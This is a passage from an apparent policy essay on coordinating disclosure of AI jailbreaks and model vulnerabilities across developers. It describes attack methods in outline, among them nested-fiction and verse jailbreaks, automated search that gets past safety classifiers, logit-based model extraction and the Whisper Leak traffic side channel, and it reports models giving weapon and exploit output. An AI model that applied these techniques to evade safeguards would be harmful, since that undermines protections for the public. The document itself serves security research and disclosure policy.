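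The loss of warning for distributors is a more serious objection. Yves-Alexis Perez wrote on 15 May that when Tarreau strips the details from his fixes, the people downstream can no longer tell which ones matter, and they miss some because they have no time to study every change in every project. Greg KH (2026) replied that from the end of 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require all projects to report their security fixes, so distributors could follow those reports. This seems optimistic, because the act's reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the reports don't go to Linux distributors.

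Others objected to publishing reports before there is a fix. ROI AI (2026), a company that took part in the thread, argued that public reports put volunteers under time pressure and help attackers, while private ones let volunteers work at their own pace. Stanley saw an advantage in public reports, which let a whole community help with the repair. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on whether a project has many capable contributors or only a few overworked ones.

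Bagnall's reply is the most useful for flaws that affect several vendors. He wrote that AI tools also make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, which is a reason to coordinate the fixes even if the flaw itself is not much of a secret. The kernel's developers can publish a fix and protect everyone who installs it, but if Alder published one on the day it received its report, it would leave Birch's and Cedar's users exposed.

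A duplicate report also isn't enough reason to end an embargo. It proves that another researcher has the flaw and makes it more likely that an attacker does, but CERT/CC's rules call for ending an embargo when there is evidence of exploitation or of working attack code in an adversary's hands. Publishing before then would give the details to every attacker when none is known to have them. A duplicate is better used to decide how long the embargo should last. Herr and colleagues suggested in 2017 that vendors should first fix the flaws that are most likely to be rediscovered. Similarly, a coordinator who receives three reports of the same flaw in two days could cut a 45-day embargo to one week, and keep the full 45 days for a flaw that only one person has reported.

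### Can two people find the same jailbreak?

There is no established figure for how often separate red teams (groups that attack a system to test it) find the same jailbreak. The 2017 studies cover only software, and their rates may not apply to jailbreaks.

It is unclear when two jailbreaks count as the same. Two software reports are duplicates if they concern the same faulty code, so one repair fixes both. Two jailbreaks might share an idea, such as asking for a dangerous recipe as dialogue in a play, without having a sentence in common. A workable test would be whether one change to the model's safeguards stops both. Developers that pay for jailbreak reports could apply this test to the reports they already hold, much as Herr's team used the bug records for Chrome and Firefox. They would have to compare records with each other to find duplicates across companies.

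There are reasons to expect a high rate of rediscovery. Anyone with an account can try prompts on a closed model without its code or much technical skill. Many people try variations on the same published tricks. If two teams run the same automated search against the same model, they may well get similar results, as people who report kernel bugs do. The publication of Copy Fail also led others to look for flaws nearby, and a new jailbreak technique could have the same effect.

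On the other hand, the number of possible prompts is enormous, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on different days. Two teams could each find a jailbreak in an afternoon and never find each other's. That would make any single jailbreak more likely to stay secret, but it would also make keeping the secret less useful. In slides from 2017, Ablon noted that a low rate of rediscovery in software may mean that flaws are hard to find, or that there are so many of them that two people rarely find the same one. If flaws are that plentiful, fixing one gives only modest protection, because an attacker who can't find the jailbreak under embargo will use another. An embargo is therefore most useful for a jailbreak that is hard to find and much more powerful than the known ones, such as a universal jailbreak against a model that has resisted earlier attempts.

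Working out a flaw from its fix should be harder for a closed model than for software. When the developer changes a filter on its own servers, it releases no code for somebody like _SiCk to read. Attackers can still probe the model. If it had always answered questions written in an old cipher and suddenly refused them all, a person who regularly sent such questions would notice, and might try the cipher on other companies' models. But the prober has to guess where to look, and ordinary updates and random variation also change a model's answers. A developer could make the flaw even harder to find by not suddenly refusing every input of one unusual kind.

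This weakens the main reason for vendors to wait for one another. Birch had to hold its finished fix for 31 days, but a developer with a closed model could often install its fix as soon as it was ready, without telling anyone, and leave the others only slightly more exposed. With an open-weight model, though, the fix is a new set of parameters that anyone can download and run beside the old one. An attacker can then send both versions thousands of prompts, without an account that could be banned, and look for prompts where the answers differ.

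Developers of closed models have another advantage in judging how secret a jailbreak still is. Every attempt passes through their servers, so if they keep records of what users send, they can search for the reported technique and see whether others used it first. Nobody could do this reliably for Log4Shell. The search might also reveal the finder's own tests, sometimes before the report arrives. A finder who checks whether an attack transfers to other models has to send it to every company whose model they test. Developers of open-weight models have no such records for copies that other people run.

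## What happened when one AI attack was reported to several developers?

In at least seven cases since 2023, finders who tested an attack on several companies' models reported it to those companies. Most of them contacted the developers privately and chose the publication date themselves. Several developers changed interfaces that leaked information, but developers often did not respond publicly to reports of jailbreaks.

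| Case and publication date | Kind of weakness | Told in advance | Notice | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack, July 2023 | Transferable jailbreak | Developers of the closed models tested | Unclear | The finders expected some exact examples to stop working |
| LeftoverLocals, January 2024 | Graphics chips that leaked data between programs | Chip makers, through CERT/CC | About four months | Fixes for some chips by publication, for others later |
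| Model extraction, March 2024 | Interfaces that revealed part of a model | Every service the finders knew to be vulnerable, and some others | Unclear | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces |
| VU#667211, April 2025 | Two transferable jailbreaks | Seven vendors, through CERT/CC | 17 to 50 days | One public statement, from DeepSeek |
| Whisper Leak, November 2025 | Encrypted traffic that revealed a conversation's topic | 28 providers by the finders' count, though they tested 11 | About five months | Four named companies added protections; others refused or did not reply |
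| Jailbreaks in verse, November 2025 | Transferable jailbreak | All nine developers tested | Unclear | Anthropic said it was reviewing the study |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, February 2026 | Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unclear | Both built specific defences |

### Two jailbreaks and one public reply

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (case number VU#667211). David Kuszmar had reported the first jailbreak, Inception, which sets one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle had reported the second, which gets a model to discuss how it should not reply.

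CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. It was more worried that nearly identical wording worked on so many services. It listed eight services affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The list for the second jailbreak was the same but without Meta AI.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Public statement | Status |
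|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March | Not affected by Inception; unknown for the second jailbreak |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown for both |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None | Unknown for both |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None | Unknown for both |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry | No entry |

The first five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's default of 45 days, while X had little more than a third of that. CERT/CC did not explain the later notices. It may have had trouble finding the right contact, since it listed Grok's vendor as X, the social network, although xAI develops the model.

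DeepSeek replied after three weeks. The example it received had apparently led the model to reveal "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections.

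This is not a denial that the jailbreak worked. But DeepSeek's status for Inception is "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC named it among the affected services on the same page. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek did not count a jailbreak as a vulnerability. In CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the note, DeepSeek is the only vendor with a status, and that status is "known not affected". A company that checks such notices automatically would therefore find no affected vendor.

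The account of the fixes is also inconsistent. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and had "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". Yet only DeepSeek's statement appears in the note, and it mentions no specific change. Other companies may have told CERT/CC about their fixes privately, or CERT/CC may have written the sentence expecting replies that never came. It revised the note on 29 April without resolving the discrepancy. Outsiders cannot tell which services changed, so the sentence is poor evidence that any particular jailbreak stopped working.

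Microsoft's position is more puzzling still. CERT/CC named Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but the note gives no sign that anyone told Microsoft.

A user of Claude or Gemini could learn nothing from this list of statuses. The Hacker News (2025) reported on the jailbreaks a few days later and named the affected services, but included no reply from any of the companies.

OpenAI had answered CERT/CC about an earlier jailbreak, also discovered by Kuszmar, that confused the model about which period of history it was discussing. CERT/CC's note on it, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (30 January 2025), concerned only OpenAI's product. Christopher Cullen, who also wrote the April note, included a reply in which OpenAI thanked the finder and said it was constantly making its models more robust, but didn't describe a repair. OpenAI may have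 felt less pressure to comment in April because that note also named its competitors, but one pair of cases can't establish that.

The April note also has no CVE number, although CVE numbers had made toolmakers more attentive in the Trojan Source disclosure. The AI developers were mostly silent, much like the suppliers of language systems when Boucher and Anderson told them about Bad Characters.

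### Jailbreaks in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would answer harmful requests written as poems. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian and sent each one once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

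The team then had DeepSeek-R1, one of the tested models, turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the plain requests to 43% for the poems. DeepSeek-R1 and two other tested models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The team suspects that this judging undercounted unsafe answers.

The increase varied widely among developers. The rate rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models (from 10% to 72%), 57 for Google's, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. A transferable attack can therefore be an emergency for one company and a minor problem for another, which would make it hard for them to agree on how long to keep it secret.

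The researchers contacted all the companies before publishing and offered them the full set of poems, according to Euronews (2025). By 1 December, only Anthropic, which had the least to fix by the team's measurements, had responded. It said it was reviewing the study.

Prandi gave a slightly different account in an interview reposted in techyes' *Ai chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*. He said not every company had replied, those that did had mixed reactions, and none seemed very concerned. He guessed that they get several such warnings a day. More companies may have answered after Euronews published its report. The team also informed the police because of some of the material the models produced.

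Neither account gives the date of the warnings, so it's unclear how long the companies had to respond. Neither describes a fix. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review in May 2026, reported that the researchers had tricked 31 systems. Bisconti told the newspaper that poetry was only one of many styles that could get past the safeguards, so training a model to refuse harmful poems would have solved only part of the problem.

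The team withheld the poems that worked and printed a harmless one about a baker instead. This probably kept some dangerous material out of circulation, but the idea behind the attack, like that behind Log4Shell, can be explained in one sentence. A developer who wanted to keep the attack secret would have had to persuade the researchers to withhold the whole finding.

### Leaks in the interface

Developers responded better when a finder could point to a particular feature that leaked information. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone with ordinary paid access could recover part of some closed models.

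The attack exploits the way a model chooses its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a prompt *p*, the model first computes a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*(*p*). Its last layer, a table of parameters called *W*, then turns them into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* · *g*(*p*)

GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so it produces about 100,000 scores for each prompt. These lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, and *h* is much smaller than 100,000. If *h* is 2,048, then after slightly more than 2,048 different prompts, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can find *h* by counting the independent lists, and can then use further algebra to recover *W*, apart from an ambiguity that cannot be removed.

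Commercial interfaces did not show every score, but some reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers could work out the hidden scores from these two features. They recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

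The researchers reported the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several popular services that weren't, in case a variant worked there. They asked for OpenAI's approval before extracting layers from its models and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The researchers had unusually good contacts, because some of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

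LeftoverLocals, published two months earlier, was closer to an ordinary hardware case. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination could leave data in memory where another program could read it, including parts of a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC had coordinated the case among chip makers since September 2023. When the flaw became public, some chips had fixes, but AMD had not finished its own. Since the chip makers had to make the repairs, the case is weak evidence about how model developers would behave.

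#### Whisper Leak

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they produce it. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece, because encrypting a piece makes it longer by a constant amount. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the user's internet provider, can record the lengths and the time between pieces.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained programs to recognise a conversation's topic from this pattern. They wrote 100 questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions, and repeated the test on 28 models. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned this topic, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. This is a projection from a limited test, and real traffic would be more varied.

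The two researchers, who work at Microsoft, began notifying providers in June 2025. They said they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from 11 hosting companies, so they may have counted models. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The researchers did not name them. They waited until November to publish so that willing vendors had time to act.

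Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post for a general audience, calls this an "industry-wide response", which is generous because it names only four companies. It gives users practical advice, such as choosing a provider with protections, using a virtual private network, or turning off the piece-by-piece display. A list of statuses like CERT/CC's would have helped them more, because customers of other providers can't learn from the post whether their provider refused, ignored the report or was still working on a fix.

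Microsoft employees found the flaw, Microsoft's security response centre helped to notify the other vendors, and its cloud service was vulnerable. Although Microsoft knew first, it was the last of the four named companies to deploy a fix, and the researchers published the following month. Their stated reason for waiting is plausible, but an independent coordinator would have avoided any suspicion that Microsoft had timed publication to suit itself.

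The fix was simple. OpenAI added a field of random text to each piece of the answer to hide its length. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral did something similar. The idea came from earlier work. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had shown in *What Was Your Prompt?* that the lengths could help an eavesdropper reconstruct a chatbot's words. Cloudflare added random padding to its own AI products that March. McDonald and Bar Or say their later reports persuaded OpenAI and Microsoft to add padding too.

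Padding only partly fixes the problem. It reduced the attack's score against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection. Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. That may be optimistic, because the same model scored 93.4% without padding in the main experiment, and the researchers estimated that at that level an eavesdropper could find one in 20 target conversations with no false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data.

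### An attack on the strongest safeguards

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) described the first widely known transferable attack on chatbots. The researchers used the parameters of open-weight models to compute odd-looking strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers told these companies about the attack before publishing. They expected some of their exact examples to stop working as a result, but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

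Developers later added classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. An outsider learns only whether the classifier blocked a message, which is too little information for the 2023 method, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Human testers spent 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's version and found only one universal jailbreak.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then automated the attack again and announced the method in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* on 17 February 2026. The program learns from blocked and unblocked attempts. It needed about 660,000 attempts and $330 to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 attempts and $210 for the one that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI scored the models' answers to difficult questions about biological misuse for correct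 technical detail. With some extra prompting, the jailbreak raised the average score from 0% to 68% for the model behind Anthropic's classifier. The average reached 76% for the model behind OpenAI's.

AISI gave both companies the results before publication. Each confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind on its classifier, built specific defences, and continued to test them with AISI. This is the fullest response to a jailbreak among the seven cases.

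The report had several advantages over others. AISI already worked with both companies on security, as its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. AISI also ran the attack from accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after sending so many blocked requests. The attack also threatened safeguards that both companies had built to prevent especially serious harm.

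AISI did not say when it told Anthropic and OpenAI, or whether it warned any other developer. Its public account left out the code, all the working attack text and some details of the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help, so other developers with similar classifiers had some protection after publication. The verse study had no comparable way to publish its finding while withholding the details that are hard to work out.

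### Why companies fixed one flaw and ignored another

xAI had protected its users against Whisper Leak by August 2025. Two months later, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. OpenAI and Mistral also fixed Whisper Leak within months, but neither has a public statement in VU#667211.

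Developers may seem to have taken interface flaws more seriously than jailbreaks partly because of who reported them. Microsoft is a large company with a team that handles security reports, while Barton-Cooper and CERT/CC's two finders reported as individuals. AISI's success suggests that a company will work on a jailbreak when the report comes from someone it knows and the attack threatens an important safeguard. CERT/CC's involvement was not enough by itself, perhaps because it had described the April jailbreaks as low in severity.

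Still, fixes for interface flaws are easier to verify and date, whoever reports the flaws. An engineer can add random padding, repeat the test to measure how much worse the eavesdropper does, and then say that the change went live in August. A developer can retrain a model to refuse a reported jailbreak, but must then decide how many rewordings to test before calling the problem fixed. In their replies to CERT/CC, DeepSeek and OpenAI promised continuing improvement, which gives a coordinator nothing to check and no date to plan around.

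Fixing a jailbreak can also restrict legitimate users. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX told Anthropic that Claude would attack a computer network if a user claimed to be testing its defences. The Spokesman-Review reported that the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. Random padding, by contrast, affects users only by using a little more bandwidth.

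The difference is one of degree, because padding left some of the leak in place and the 2024 interface changes only made extraction harder. Still, developers could describe what they had changed, which made a publication date useful.

### Were any of these cases embargoes?

LeftoverLocals came closest to a joint disclosure by many vendors, with CERT/CC coordinating a group of chip makers. In the cases that model developers had to handle, there is no public evidence that they agreed with one another on a disclosure date. The finders or CERT/CC notified them privately and then published.

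VU#667211 had a coordinator and a single publication date, but CERT/CC may have set that date under its own policy. The developers were silent, so it is unclear whether they accepted an embargo or even discussed one. In the Whisper Leak case, each provider deployed its protection when it was ready. That was sensible, because waiting for every provider would have meant waiting for companies that had refused to do anything.

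No source reports a leak in any of the seven cases, but OpenAI's fix for Whisper Leak was visible about two months before the researchers published. The new field was named "obfuscation", and the matching change to OpenAI's public code library was online by 12 September. Anyone who remembered the 2024 attack could have guessed the field's purpose. The change would not have revealed the new finding that an eavesdropper could often identify the topic even when a provider sent several tokens at a time. Nobody seems to have used this clue to publish the attack early.

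The absence of leaks is less impressive for the jailbreaks, because few people would have noticed a leak. Bisconti and colleagues describe role-play and fictional settings as standard ways to get around safeguards, so an early post about Inception would have looked like many others. The Hacker News article that covered the two jailbreaks from CERT/CC also listed three other recent attacks on AI systems. Attackers who knew nothing of Inception had many other methods to try during those 50 days.

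Finders who want to arrange a real embargo may also face a legal obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements leave it unclear whether someone who reports a transferable jailbreak to one company may tell another.

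## Which channels can reach many AI developers at once?

Suppose a doctoral student finds a prompt that gets models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to explain how to make a chemical weapon. She wants all five companies to fix the problem before she publishes a paper about it. She can report to each developer separately, ask a coordinator to do it for her, or tell one developer and hope it passes the report to the others.

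### Five developers, five sets of rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes open to outsiders in August 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a specific programme for jailbreaks of this kind.

| Developer | Route for a chemical-weapon jailbreak | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty programme for researchers it accepts | Participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after a fix |
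| OpenAI | A bounty programme for researchers it accepts | A confidentiality agreement covers the prompts, answers, findings and correspondence |
| Google | Feedback buttons in the product, and a form for unlawful content | The finder can't describe the method or track the report |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A safety email address | Barton-Cooper's own report got only an automated reply |

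If the student joins Anthropic's programme, she must agree not to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". She may then not be free to tell OpenAI that her prompt also works on its model. If she joins OpenAI's programme instead, its terms may likewise keep her from telling Anthropic. She would do better to write to all five companies before signing anything, though the bounty might then be her only reason to sign. She no longer has that option if she joined first and found the prompt while testing for the programme.

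Bounty programmes' confidentiality agreements are much stricter than an embargo. CERT/CC treats an embargo as a social agreement with a definite end, while a confidentiality agreement is a contract that can last indefinitely. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Developers do have a good reason for some secrecy. If the student posted her prompt before the companies had fixed their models, anyone could use it. Instructions for a chemical weapon also stay dangerous even after every model refuses to give them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. But they would let a finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and privately tell governments and other affected developers. This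 seems right, because the danger of publishing an attack doesn't justify stopping a finder from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

Some researchers may be staying away from bounties because of the agreements they would have to sign. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that the agreement would silence participants. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that signing "is a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many people decided not to apply.

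The student may also worry about getting into trouble for the testing, because developers' usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers. Many vulnerability programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but it may not apply to someone who reports a jailbreak to a programme that excludes jailbreaks.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies. They took the names from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market-research firm, and sorted the companies into three groups:

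- 46 proactive vendors explained which AI flaws they accepted, or gave a separate address for them. Nine of these actively encouraged reports, often with testing guides or example cases.
- 115 silent vendors did not address AI flaws in their policies.
- 103 restrictive vendors turned AI reports away or, far more often, had no reporting channel at all.

Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. The researchers give this as an acceptance rate of 27%, but the figure describes very few companies because the other 253 vendors took no explicit position. Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned it accepted such reports.

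The sample includes many companies that sell data-analysis tools or build applications on other firms' models. Only 8% of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 36% of the whole sample, so our student would have less trouble finding an address than the overall figure suggests. She might still have trouble getting anyone to accept a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues counted Google and Meta among the companies that most encouraged AI reports, but a year later Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

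Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google wrote that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix might be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that it could not consistently reproduce, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly. GitHub accepted some low risks to make its product more usable.

Google's point about the user's session does not fit the student's jailbreak, whose victims would be people who had never used the model. It makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the main concern is whether an attacker can reach somebody else's account or data. Meta's concern about reproducibility does not apply either, because a universal jailbreak works repeatedly by definition, though the concern is reasonable for a prompt that worked once.

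Google has also argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides may be thinking of different repairs. A developer can sometimes add a classifier for one dangerous subject quickly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after AISI's report, but making a model resist every kind of jailbreak is an unsolved research problem.

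### One form for several recipients

The student could ask CERT/CC to contact all five companies, but she may never have heard of it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about coordinators, and that many did not know about the developers' own channels either. Some researchers had asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

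The team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of developers, coordinators and public databases of AI failures. Three allowed anonymous reports and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the form for ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. CERT/CC's form had 13 required fields.

Eight systems, including Anthropic's and Google's, had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But a policy that permits sharing evidently doesn't guarantee it. Longpre and colleagues also write that recipients do not share reports by default, and that the finder must usually contact every affected company.

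The team designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to reduce this work. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including CERT/CC, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also asked security researchers to report real flaws using early versions of the tool. The researchers wanted a short form, while the companies wanted enough detail to act. A developer who hears only that "Claude" has a flaw, for example, doesn't know which version and mode of Claude the finder used, or whether the finder reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product.

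FLARE-AI starts with a few questions about the type of flaw, then displays only the fields relevant to that type. A finder must complete as few as six fields, though the longest version has 30. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The student could download the report and send it herself, without the tool storing a copy. Or she could select several developers, coordinators and incident databases and send it to all of them at once.

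According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the tool came out in July 2026 and can send reports directly to CERT/CC for coordination. They describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers' willingness to take part.

CERT/CC advises coordinators to get each company's agreement to an embargo before showing it the report. A finder who sends the report straight to five developers loses the chance to get their agreement before they see it. If the student wants a common publication date, she should probably send the full report only to CERT/CC and let its staff approach the companies.

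Copies can also be dangerous in themselves. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that a finder might unintentionally distribute illegal images as evidence of a flaw. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. Instructions for a chemical weapon raise a similar concern, since a developer may need the prompt and some proof that it works but has little need for the full instructions.

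Going through CERT/CC may also cost the student money. The Trojan Source team found that companies typically pay nothing for a report that arrives through CERT/CC. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, of which 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

A coordinator also cannot make a developer treat a jailbreak as a flaw. CERT/CC delivered the reports behind VU#667211 to seven vendors, and only DeepSeek replied publicly.

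### What the developers tell one another

Developers can also share reports among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share three kinds of information about the most capable AI models. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, these are flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as the groups behind an attack, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

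The agreement is voluntary and covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The FMF had already tried something similar on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gave no number of reports, no example of a shared jailbreak and no indication of how quickly anyone had fixed one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange new jailbreaks within hours or only send occasional summaries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the Forum to publish figures on how much its members use the agreement.

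The FMF also said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models. This matters for transferable attacks because they can affect non-members too. FMF members make five of the eight services that CERT/CC listed as affected by Inception, but the makers of the other three, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI, are not members. If the student told Anthropic about her prompt and Anthropic told every other member, xAI would still not know about it.

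This kind of sharing differs from an embargo because it does not include the finder. Suppose Anthropic passes the student's report to Google. She has promised Google nothing and may not know that it has the report, and neither company has promised her a fix or a publication date. She can publish the next day unless she has signed a confidentiality agreement, in which case she may have to stay silent for as long as the companies choose to discuss her work.

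Private sharing may still be enough to get closed models fixed. But it loses the pressure of a publication date, and a finder who sees no agreed route to publication may go public alone. Members could reduce the problem by telling the finder which companies have received the report and asking each to agree to a date.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an AI model was unavailable to all its users for more than two weeks because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was.

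Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that blocked many hacking-related requests. It gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's protections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

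The US government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic complained that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the order did not explain the security concern in detail. It said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people over this jailbreak.

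Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 could all find them, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the same exploit code for the one vulnerability. If this is right, other developers had nothing to fix and an embargo would have served no purpose.

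The technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in defending its product. The government's public explanation was much less detailed. The Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, lifted them on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not describe the danger.

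Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

As FMF members, Amazon and Anthropic already had a private way to share such a finding. Anthropic does not say in either account whether Amazon used it, when Amazon first told the company, or how the report reached the government. So the case can't show whether private disclosure failed or nobody tried it.

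#### Different terms for cyber jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. A finder may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports.

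These terms are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, but they wouldn't help our student, because her jailbreak concerns chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, and the timing supports this, though there may be other reasons. Computer security researchers have long published flaws so that defenders can repair them, but publishing a weapon recipe helps defenders much less. That is a good reason to keep the recipe secret, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic lets cyber finders tell OpenAI about a shared jailbreak and leaves chemical-weapon finders unsure whether they may.

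Anthropic also promised to tell the US government promptly about significant jailbreaks, so officials may hear about one reported to Anthropic while it is still under embargo. A Chinese developer in the same embargo might dislike this as much as American companies dislike China's two-day reporting rule.

### How serious is one jailbreak?

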